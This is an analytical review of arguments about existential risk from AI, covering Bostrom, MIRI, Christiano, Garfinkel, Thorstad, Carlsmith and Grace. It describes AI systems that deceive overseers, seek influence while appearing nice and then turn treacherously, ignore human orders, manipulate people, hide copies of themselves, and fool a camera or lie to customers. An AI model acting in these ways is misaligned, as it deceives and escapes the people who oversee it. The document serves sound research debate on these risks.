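### Too clever to misread its orders

Cegłowski compared the AI in these scenarios to a genie that grants wishes too literally. Many people find this absurd because they expect a machine clever enough to outwit humanity to know what its makers meant. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes this objection to a story in which an AI tries to make people happy by connecting all their brains to a dopamine drip. It quotes MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which warned about a machine "successfully designed with motivations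 of benevolence towards humanity". That wording invites the objection, since a benevolent machine would presumably care that people were begging it to stop.

Proponents usually answer that the machine would understand its programmers' objections and not care. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes this view to Yudkowsky. On this account, the AI listens to the protests and realizes that its programmers consider its goal a mistake, but carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want. MIRI's 2017 research agenda made a similar point by comparison with evolution, noting that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

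Whether this answer works depends on the machine's goal. A better understanding of English won't change a machine's goal of raising dopamine levels, but it will make a machine behave better if its goal is to do what its programmers mean. The objection therefore doesn't contradict orthogonality, but it does suggest a kind of machine that developers might try to build. A dispute over how hard that would be arose in 2023.

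### What MIRI had said about human values

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some critics said this refuted MIRI's old stories about genies. Matthew Barnett made a subtler claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He denied that MIRI had expected AI systems not to understand human values, and later added a warning at the top of his post asking readers not to interpret him as saying it had.

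Barnett distinguished three problems: getting an AI to understand human values, obtaining an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI care about those ratings. People could use such a function directly, whereas an AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected the second and third problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the second.

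Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was getting something as complicated as human values into its preferences, and he compared GPT-4's success to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that this answered a claim he hadn't made. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger then went through Barnett's quotations in detail, but again argued mostly that MIRI had never expected AI to misunderstand people. After Barnett explained the distinction once more, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem.

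In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called an Outcome Pump, which changes the probabilities of events. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building but has only "wished for her to become more distant from the center of the building", so the device may throw her out of it. The story is good evidence that Yudkowsky thought a safe wish would be very hard to spell out, but little evidence that he expected AI to lack understanding, because an Outcome Pump doesn't understand or misunderstand anyone.

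Nate Soares, also at MIRI, wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". This supports Barnett, although Soares noted in the same paper that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because Mickey had told it to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. He explained that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

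MIRI's 2017 agenda supports both sides. It stated that building systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" would not be sufficient, as Yudkowsky and Bensinger argued. It also called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", as Barnett argued. But it suggested that machines might learn values from data, as they learn to recognize cats in pictures. GPT-4 did roughly that, so the agenda had named the method, though MIRI did not expect it to work so soon.

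Barnett's best evidence that MIRI considered this function important is a page on Arbital, a website that hosted many of MIRI's explanations. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value, with the comment that this "probably solves the whole problem". GPT-4's answers to questions in English fall far short of that, but Barnett thought the judgement of an average human would be good enough.

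MIRI's writers described specifying human values as hard, but they did not rest their case on machines failing to understand people. Their texts are less clear about how much of the total difficulty they attributed to specification. Bensinger remembered it as a smallish part, and granted that MIRI's term "value specification" had been needlessly confusing. He also conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to become so good at language so early. Barnett later wrote that he had been "too careless" with his language and should have made his post harder to misread.

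Other participants asked what difference a good specification would make. One compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answered what is good. Another replied that a language model inside the system could share its knowledge and keep up with its decisions, which a stranger on the phone can't do. Someone also pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including harmful ones.

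That last point bears on one of Bostrom's reasons for saying "easily", which was that simple goals are easier to build in than human values. If a trained system already contains a good representation of human values, the difference may be smaller than he thought. That would weaken his reason but would not affect the orthogonality thesis. The worry about literal genies also remains. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives the invented example of an AI agent that is asked for coffee and buys a coffee plantation, or orders a cup for delivery in three weeks. Mistakes like this matter more now that AI agents can spend money without checking first.

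### Restating the critics

Swoboda and colleagues wrote out the critics' arguments as numbered premises, as Danaher and others had done for Bostrom's. They built three arguments from interviews, opinion pieces and blogs. They named people only as examples, and declined to attribute any premise or conclusion to them. This is a reasonable way to test an argument, but refuting one of these reconstructions doesn't show that any particular critic was wrong.

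The **Argument from Human Frailty** starts from the idea that AI is dangerous only in combination with human ignorance, carelessness or malice. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty is involved.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People already have other reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.
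5. **Conclusion:** there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues thought the fourth premise was the weakest, because people might have to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter. They also questioned the first premise, because several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combined their results. A defender could call the failure to coordinate a frailty too, but then every technological accident involves frailty and the premise is uninformative. Finally, people may be unable to overcome their frailties in time. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that some of them must be badly wrong.

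Bostrom's premises could all be true even if the argument succeeded. A developer who gives a superintelligence the wrong goal shows the kind of frailty that the first line describes. The argument is about how to spend money on the problem, and someone who thinks AI will kill everyone unless people become more careful could accept most of it.

### Checkpoints as opportunities and as warnings

The **Checkpoints for Intervention Argument** holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had failed to stop it at several points. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. On the first point, the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The argument concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe by intervening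 at any of these points.

Swoboda and colleagues saw little hope in the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. They thought the decision whether to build one was a more promising checkpoint, but only if people could recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

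Part of this assessment depends on Bostrom's very demanding definition. Cutting off the electricity might work against a dangerous system that had no superhuman talent for persuasion or hacking. The conclusion that people *can* prevent a catastrophe is also compatible with "will unless stopped". Swoboda and colleagues noted this themselves, and added that the campaign for a pause relied on the same idea.

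They took the fullest statement of the argument from a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. The essay responded to a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Richards and colleagues argued only that the risk from superintelligence didn't deserve that rank. They accepted that this kind of extinction was possible but extremely unlikely, and supported some research on it. They described their checkpoints both as chances for people to intervene and as "red flags" that would show when the danger had become more urgent. The reconstruction leaves out the red flags and concludes that humanity can prevent the disaster, which is a stronger claim than the essay's.

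The difference affects which objections work. If nobody could switch off a superintelligence, that would count heavily against the reconstruction, but a warning decades earlier could still be useful. The essay's main warning sign is the full automation of mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacturing. Richards and colleagues argued that until then a superintelligence would need people and would presumably try to preserve them. Bostrom partly agrees, since his pi-calculating machine also cooperates while people are useful to it. He disagrees with them about whether anyone would notice in time that the cooperation was about to end.

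The objection about manipulation does apply to the essay, because a machine that could persuade people to work for it might become dangerous long before full automation. Richards and colleagues had considered this and recommended education and software like those used against phishing, which seems a weak defence against a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues didn't mention that reply, so their version claims more than the essay and omits one of its defences. They say plainly that exact interpretation isn't their aim, but their version still shows that critics of AI risk can be misread as easily as its proponents.

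### What a distraction would show

Richards and colleagues also argued that attention is finite, so making extinction a priority would take some of it away from surveillance, biased software and the effects of AI on workers. Swoboda and colleagues treated this separately as the **Distraction Argument**. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

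They doubted both premises. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the popularity of ChatGPT explained this better than talk of extinction. California's governor had signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also denied that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another, but allowed that there might be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

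This evidence shows that present harms were still receiving attention in 2023 and 2024, but the Distraction Argument requires only that they would have received more if fewer people had talked about extinction. One governor's decisions can't settle whether they would have. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski can't either, because it gave no evidence for its claim that attention to one kind of danger will "probably" draw attention to others.

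Better evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts from other AI harms would not make the arguments for existential risk stronger or weaker. Suppose researchers measured how often newspaper articles about extinction displace articles about biased hiring software. Bostrom's five steps would be equally plausible whether the researchers found that this always happens or never does. Even if it never does, a critic could still reject the steps by arguing that intelligence brings less power than Bostrom thinks. The probability of a takeover matters only for the further question of whether the displacement is a mistake.

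## 2018 to 2026: does the argument need a sudden jump?

Cegłowski doubted that machines could improve themselves as quickly as Bostrom feared, and some of the people most worried about AI have similar doubts. Paul Christiano, for example, argued in 2014 that no project was likely to leap far ahead of everyone else, but he still thought that humans might permanently lose control of the future to AI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen over several years, with AI systems in use throughout the economy and no single machine taking its makers by surprise.

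A critic who shows that AI will improve gradually has therefore not answered Christiano. It also matters what the critic means by "gradually". AI might jump abruptly to the human level, jump from there to far above it, or keep accelerating without any jump until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

### Two gradual failures

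Christiano's first scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. An AI system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than the number of actual crimes.

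Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap. Automated police forces might bring down complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain. Investors who want to change the world might end up with advisers who only convince them that they are changing it. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, until the systems became too complicated for people to correct. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. For a while people really would be getting richer, so intellectuals could keep arguing about whether anything was wrong.

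In the second scenario, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training keeps whichever systems perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Selecting systems that seem nice doesn't help much, since it gives an influence-seeking system a reason to seem nice. This is the treacherous turn again, spread across many systems. They stay useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once, and then they have more to gain from controlling what happens next than from staying useful. Humans could also lose control without a visible disaster, for example if generals give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

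Neither of Christiano's scenarios needs a singleton. Bostrom's machine has to be far ahead of its rivals, but Christiano's systems together only have to be far ahead of people. The conclusion also differs, because in the first scenario people may survive and even spread to other stars, with human values as one weak influence among many. Although that isn't extinction, it would probably count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

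Christiano thought that fast progress would make both problems worse, and that very fast progress would make them arise inside one laboratory and look more like the familiar story of a takeover.

### What the jump does for Bostrom

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of Bostrom's case: a sharp jump in capability, a focus on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want), and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Christiano and Katja Grace had kept the focus on alignment but dropped the assumption of a jump. Adamczewski argued that three parts of Bostrom's reasoning depend on the jump: the decisive strategic advantage, the treacherous turn, and the claim that people can't solve the problem by trial and error.

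To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a system has to overcome other AI systems as well as people, and if progress is gradual, its rivals may be nearly as capable. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also says this outcome arguably requires a large jump. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) It found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in technology, and it found the reasons for treating AI as an exception unpersuasive, though "not decisively so". But a jump isn't strictly necessary, because smooth but very fast growth can turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

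The treacherous turn becomes less likely if weaker systems try to deceive people and fail before any system is clever enough to succeed. Trial and error also becomes more useful if developers can make and correct mistakes on similar but weaker systems before they face a dangerous one. After a jump, they would face it without that experience.

However, people may notice a fault without fixing it. Suppose an AI sales agent lies to one customer in a thousand. Its owner may know this and keep using the agent because it earns far more than the refunds cost, and its successor may lie too. Gradual progress gives people a chance to correct such faults, but Bostrom's critics still have to show that people will do so.

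The philosopher Will MacAskill said in a podcast interview that many of the most prominent people in the field were no longer pushing Bostrom's arguments. He saw this as a large change in their basic assumptions. Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* was partly a reply to him. Martin thought people had become less confident in a jump but had not wholly changed their assumptions.

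Martin mainly argued that progress can be fast without being discontinuous. Guns were at first worse than crossbows and improved over centuries, and the industrial revolution sped up that improvement without causing a jump. Powered flight did arrive suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons did too, because a chain reaction doesn't happen until every component is in place. AI attracts too much effort to be like early flight, so someone who expects a jump needs a reason to think that intelligence is like a chain reaction.

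According to Martin, the old argument about self-improvement shows that a machine slightly more capable than people would improve itself very quickly if it appeared in a world with no other AI. Christiano agreed, but he expected weaker AI systems to speed up research before then, so that the world would already have changed a great deal by the time such a machine existed. On this view, superintelligence could even arrive sooner than it would with a sudden jump, because AI would start helping with the research earlier.

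Martin and MacAskill may both be right. Christiano and Bostrom both accept the claim about a machine with no rivals, and both think capable systems could have goals people don't want. But Bostrom's argument requires that the first superintelligence actually have no serious rivals, while Christiano expects it to have many. If we distinguish arguments by their inferences, Bostrom and Christiano make different arguments from some of the same premises.

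### Garfinkel's three objections

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, July 2020) is a long interview with Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who had entered the field after reading *Superintelligence*. By "classic" arguments he meant those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He concentrated on them because they had been the most influential and had been developed at length, while the newer ones rested on a few blog posts.

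His first objection was that these arguments assume a "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI has only modest effects on the world until, over perhaps a day or a month, someone's computer gains roughly the abilities of a human mind. Garfinkel (2020) called this "sudden emergence" in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* and distinguished it from an "explosive aftermath", in which the system then becomes far more capable. Authors often discuss the two together, but each needs its own argument.

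Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would take over more tasks each year. The first system able to do everything a person can would then already be much better than people at most of it, and it would enter a world full of other powerful systems. He also took seriously his colleague Eric Drexler's view that specialized systems might remain more useful than general ones, just as assembly-line workers do better with one job each.

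People who expect sudden emergence often point to evolution. Relatively few generations separate chimpanzees, which make crude tools, from humans, who have gone to the moon. Garfinkel found this argument interesting but had never seen anyone develop it for more than about a page. He told Lempel and colleagues that he put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, which he called a somewhat made-up number. He was much less doubtful about acceleration, and gave at least a one in three chance that the world would eventually start changing radically faster. If it did, he gave less than a 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less.

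Garfinkel argued that without a jump, people would see problems coming. In one experiment, a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. Garfinkel expected many more small deceptions like this before any that could destroy the world. If 50 systems each lie once, and each has an independent 90% chance of getting away with it, the chance that nobody catches any of them is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. But the chances may not be independent, because copies of one system could all use the same trick. Christiano had also warned that if people deal well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response.

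Garfinkel's second objection was to the idea of a deadline, that people must learn to give machines good goals before the machines become too intelligent. He thought progress on goals and progress on capability were too entangled for this, because slow progress on goals would also delay useful machines. Suppose engineers reward a house-cleaning robot for removing dust. It may rip open cushions and throw away dusty heirlooms, and the engineers won't have a useful robot until they find a better way to convey what people want. Garfinkel admitted that there could be an "unhappy valley", where an AI city planner, for example, might be good enough for a city to use but still have faults that nobody notices for years.

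His third objection was that even if most possible goals would lead a powerful machine to do terrible things, it doesn't follow that we will probably build such a machine. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but engineers don't choose designs at random. Instrumental convergence could still hold, but proponents would also need a reason to think that the process of building AI will produce harmful goals.

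Garfinkel found flaws in the argument but didn't conclude that AI was safe. He compared himself to someone who finds a doubtful assumption and missing steps in a mathematical proof. The proof fails as written, but it may be repairable, and the theorem may still be true. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. His remaining concern was that AI systems already have safety problems, and that the danger may grow as they become more powerful. He later put the core of this worry more fully, still without requiring a sudden jump: if people build systems more powerful than themselves, with goals that differ from theirs, they won't be able to stop those systems, and it may be hard to rule out small but important differences in goals.

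He was cautious about the newer arguments too. He told Lempel and colleagues that Robin Hanson had read Christiano as describing a principal-agent problem, in which people hire someone whose interests differ from their own. A mechanic, for example, may recommend an unnecessary repair. Hanson objected that nothing in the economic literature suggests a smarter agent makes the problem worse. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone is the problem. But a customer can ask another mechanic, whereas Christiano was worried about a time when people can't judge the work and every second opinion comes from another AI system. Hanson's objection also doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, because the superintelligence Bostrom describes doesn't need anyone to hire it.

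### Did Bostrom make the argument Garfinkel attacked?

Søren Elverlin answered the interview with 80 minutes of video, which he summarized in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. His main complaint was that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He added that this is hard to check because a spoken interview lacks precise references.

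Garfinkel had partly anticipated the complaint. He said that, as far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* does not directly compare a brain in a box with a smooth expansion of abilities. He was treating the brain in a box as an unstated premise, which is legitimate if the author needs the premise and would accept it. Bostrom needs one project to get far ahead. A brain in a box is one way for that to happen, but fast and smooth growth is another, so Bostrom is not committed to the premise. Without it, however, he has less reason to think that a singleton will form.

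The third objection also applies less directly to Bostrom's text than to other people's. Garfinkel illustrated it with passages from Yudkowsky's essays and a MIRI talk. Bostrom instead expected bad goals because he thought simple goals are probably easier to build into an AI than human values. To apply to his argument, the objection would have to be that developers won't settle for a simple goal just because it is easier. The example of the cleaning robot supports that version of the objection.

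Elverlin also thought that Garfinkel had avoided a question. Lempel had asked him whether AI systems with narrow abilities would quickly produce human-level AI if they were very good at programming AI. Garfinkel answered that applied science involves many different tasks, and gave computer chip manufacturing as an example. Lempel agreed that he should have pressed the point. He also directed Elverlin to Garfinkel's written notes. Elverlin had seen and dismissed them early on, which he granted might have been a mistake.

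### Thorstad's target

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case against rapid self-improvement. He was willing to grant that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputed that its general intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He used "discontinuity" to mean the resulting break in human history, which could happen even if intelligence grew smoothly.

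He stressed how much growth this requires. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Proponents often have in mind hyperbolic growth, which is faster still and would become infinite on a particular date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compared this with a 1960 model that extrapolated the world's population to infinity by 2026.

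Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt. One is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. The others are reasons to expect growth to slow down:

- **Ideas become harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- **Bottlenecks.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
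- **Physical limits.** Transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces dangerous amounts of heat.
- **Poor returns on computing power.** In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance.

The last of these depends partly on how we measure performance. In chess, for example, a 400-point rating lead means that a player should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred times as much. A rating that rises in a straight line is therefore exponential growth on another reasonable scale. Thorstad could answer that proponents have to say which scale measures intelligence, as he has asked them to do.

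Progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, because better AI systems also do more research. Suppose that the first doubling of ability takes a year, that each doubling needs 50% more research than the one before, and that a system with twice the ability does research twice as fast. The second doubling then takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each doubling needed three times as much research as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow. Thorstad acknowledged that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns, but he objected that nobody had shown that gains in research speed would outpace the growing difficulty for long enough to produce such an explosion.

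He found Chalmers's evidence for this especially thin. Chalmers supported his amplification premise by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. That is a single example from the beginning of the field, when discoveries were easiest. Thorstad also noted that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines.

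Bostrom gave a more elaborate argument, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty also falls in proportion as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom illustrated falling difficulty by supposing that computers double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he described as roughly in line with history. But Thorstad cited an economic study which found that keeping up the pace of improvement in chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, which suggests that difficulty has risen, at least for hardware.

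### How much growth the arguments need

Chalmers does need something like the claim that Thorstad attacked, because he predicted that AI++ would follow within decades of AI passing the human level. His prediction doesn't require hyperbolic growth. If a thousandfold increase is enough, doubling every two years would produce it in 20 years. But the doublings have to continue, and Thorstad doubts that they would.

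Thorstad also treated the singularity hypothesis, along with orthogonality and instrumental convergence, as one of three key claims in the argument he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom predicted very fast growth, but his five steps require only a machine that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field and is far enough ahead of its rivals to form a singleton. A machine ten times as capable as any person might qualify if its closest rival were no better than a person. Thorstad claimed only that his objection puts "pressure" on this argument, which seems right because the objection removes Bostrom's main reason for expecting such a lead.

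Later authors often make the argument without assuming a sudden jump. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts with AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. These premises include no claim about how fast AI improves itself. MIRI's *The Problem* says only that self-improvement *can* produce an intelligence explosion, and argues that even without one, AI with the full range of human abilities would greatly outperform people because of its speed and memory.

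Thorstad approved of attempts to do without the singularity hypothesis, but thought that this made it harder to show that AI could form a singleton, that it could cause an existential catastrophe without extraordinary powers, and that people should act now when the danger may be far off. The first difficulty doesn't apply to Christiano, whose scenarios don't include a singleton, but the second applies to everyone. Thorstad pointed out that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail, so showing that AI could cause financial disasters or misfire weapons isn't enough. Christiano's first scenario avoids part of this second difficulty because it ends in loss of control rather than extinction.

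In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author replied to critics like Thorstad by distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argued that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. They also modeled mathematically when strong growth would occur. One reader questioned the model's assumption that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research, since copies of one system share its blind spots. The co-author answered that companies also face a problem when they hire more people, because each new recruit tends to be less talented than the last. Similarly, *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* forecasts perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing.

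### Which versions survive without a jump

The table separates the arrival of human-level AI without a jump, which Garfinkel expected, from an early slowdown in self-improvement, which Thorstad's objections suggest.

| Version | If AI reaches the human level gradually | If self-improvement soon slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Chalmers** | Unaffected | Loses the amplification premise |
| **Bostrom** | Weaker, unless smooth growth is fast enough to create a large lead | Loses the main reason to expect a singleton |
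| **Müller and Cannon's two premises** | Unaffected | Unaffected if AI still becomes superintelligent |
| **Christiano** | Unaffected | Unaffected if AI still outperforms human reasoning |
| **Carlsmith** | Unaffected | Unaffected if AI still becomes good enough at the tasks that bring power |

MIRI's position is less clear. *The Problem* doesn't treat an intelligence explosion as necessary for AI to be dangerous. But Clara Collier's review of MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, started a dispute over whether the book's argument depends on a sudden takeoff.

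Calling a version "unaffected" means only that it doesn't contain the premise. Garfinkel cared about a jump because without one, people will notice faults and correct them, and that reasoning also counts against the gradual versions. It counts most against Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which have to survive many years of use among people who are looking for them, and less against his first scenario, where people may see that something is wrong but be unable to fix it.

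Even gradual progress can leave people little time to correct problems. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the one next to it but the descent is still fast. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. On that timeline, a government that noticed a problem at the start and took five years to pass a law would pass it after those systems had arrived.

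## 2021 to 2023: proponents write out their own premises

Before 2021, critics who wanted to test the argument for AI risk often had to assemble it themselves. Between 2021 and 2023, three people who worked on the problem wrote out their own premises. Joe Carlsmith did so to estimate the risk, Katja Grace to look for weaknesses in the argument, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger to answer a request from David Chalmers. None of them simply restated Bostrom's argument, so an objection to his may not apply to theirs.

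### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, in April 2021. His argument is about "APS" (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands reasonably well what it could achieve by gaining power over people. The premises cover the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

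| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
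| **Power-seeking:** some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Raising only the feasibility and incentives premises to 100% would bring the product to 9.9%, so someone could nearly double the estimate without changing their mind about alignment.

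The alignment premise is a comparison, and a system passes Carlsmith's test if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets, even if its goals aren't exactly human. Developers might manage this with slightly wrong goals by limiting the system's abilities or watching it closely. Carlsmith gave the premise only a 40% probability, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems and because a system that successfully pretends to be safe is a fairly specific thing to expect. But companies may overestimate their control over a very profitable system, or deploy it knowing the danger because their competitors will.

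Carlsmith also gave the disempowerment premise 40%. People might still contain AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion). Carlsmith thought things would be "looking dire" by then, but that the world might still respond effectively.

### What Carlsmith leaves out

None of the six premises mentions a singleton, an intelligence explosion or a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith counted the effects of power-seeking in aggregate, which means many systems could disempower humanity together. He said he didn't consider a sudden or concentrated takeoff essential to the case, as some people do. Speed does affect his 40% estimate for the disempowerment premise, because fast progress would leave less time to correct failures before they grew. Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden jump therefore count against that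 premise, but Carlsmith had already allowed for gradual progress in his estimate.

Carlsmith didn't make orthogonality a premise either. Under the catastrophe premise, he discussed the idea behind Müller and Cannon's objection, that very intelligent systems might come to want what is right. If they did, losing power to them would be much less bad. In a footnote, he credited Chalmers with the observation that intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if orthogonality is true. He doubted that good goals being "intrinsically right" would make such systems converge on them, and gave the catastrophe premise a probability of 95%.

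Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation barely applies here, because Carlsmith defined his systems by what they can do and said that very little would rest on the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon also argued that a machine with such broad understanding might revise its goals. That point still applies, as a reason to lower the catastrophe or alignment figure.

Carlsmith thought AI systems might harm people because people were competing with them or trying to stop them. His argument doesn't use Bostrom's point that human bodies contain useful atoms. His conclusion doesn't require extinction, so Thorstad's observation that killing everyone is very hard doesn't refute it, although permanently disempowering nearly everyone would be hard too. Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking, and critics have since attacked it directly.

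Even a careful restatement can change what a critic has to show. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premises with simpler claims and warns that the two sets are not identical. For example, it replaces his premise that safe systems are harder to build than dangerous ones with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. A critic could refute Carlsmith's premise by proving that safe systems are no harder to build, but the simpler claim could still be true because a careless company might build a dangerous system anyway.

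### Grace's basic case

Grace had led the reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, restated the argument in order to list the holes she saw in it. By "superhuman" she meant only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower standard than Bostrom's superintelligence. Her outline has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
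2. If they are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

She supported the last step with two scenarios, either of which would be enough. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps after an intelligence explosion, or it might gradually gather more power and resources than people have. Her argument therefore covers both Bostrom's scenario and something like Christiano's, so a critic who rules out the rapid scenario still has to address the gradual one.

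Grace's first doubt was whether "goal-directed" means the same thing throughout the argument. A system that always does whatever best serves a single measure of success has a reason to control anything that might help. But she could imagine a household robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which might tidy a house very reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. Businesses might prefer such rule-based systems if the other kind kept doing damage, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unexpected means. In the world she described, an AI system works on making Walmart profitable without ever considering building nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains.

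This equivocation is separate from the one between the two meanings of "intelligence". If businesses want one kind of goal-directedness and only another kind is dangerous, her first step can be true without supporting the second step.

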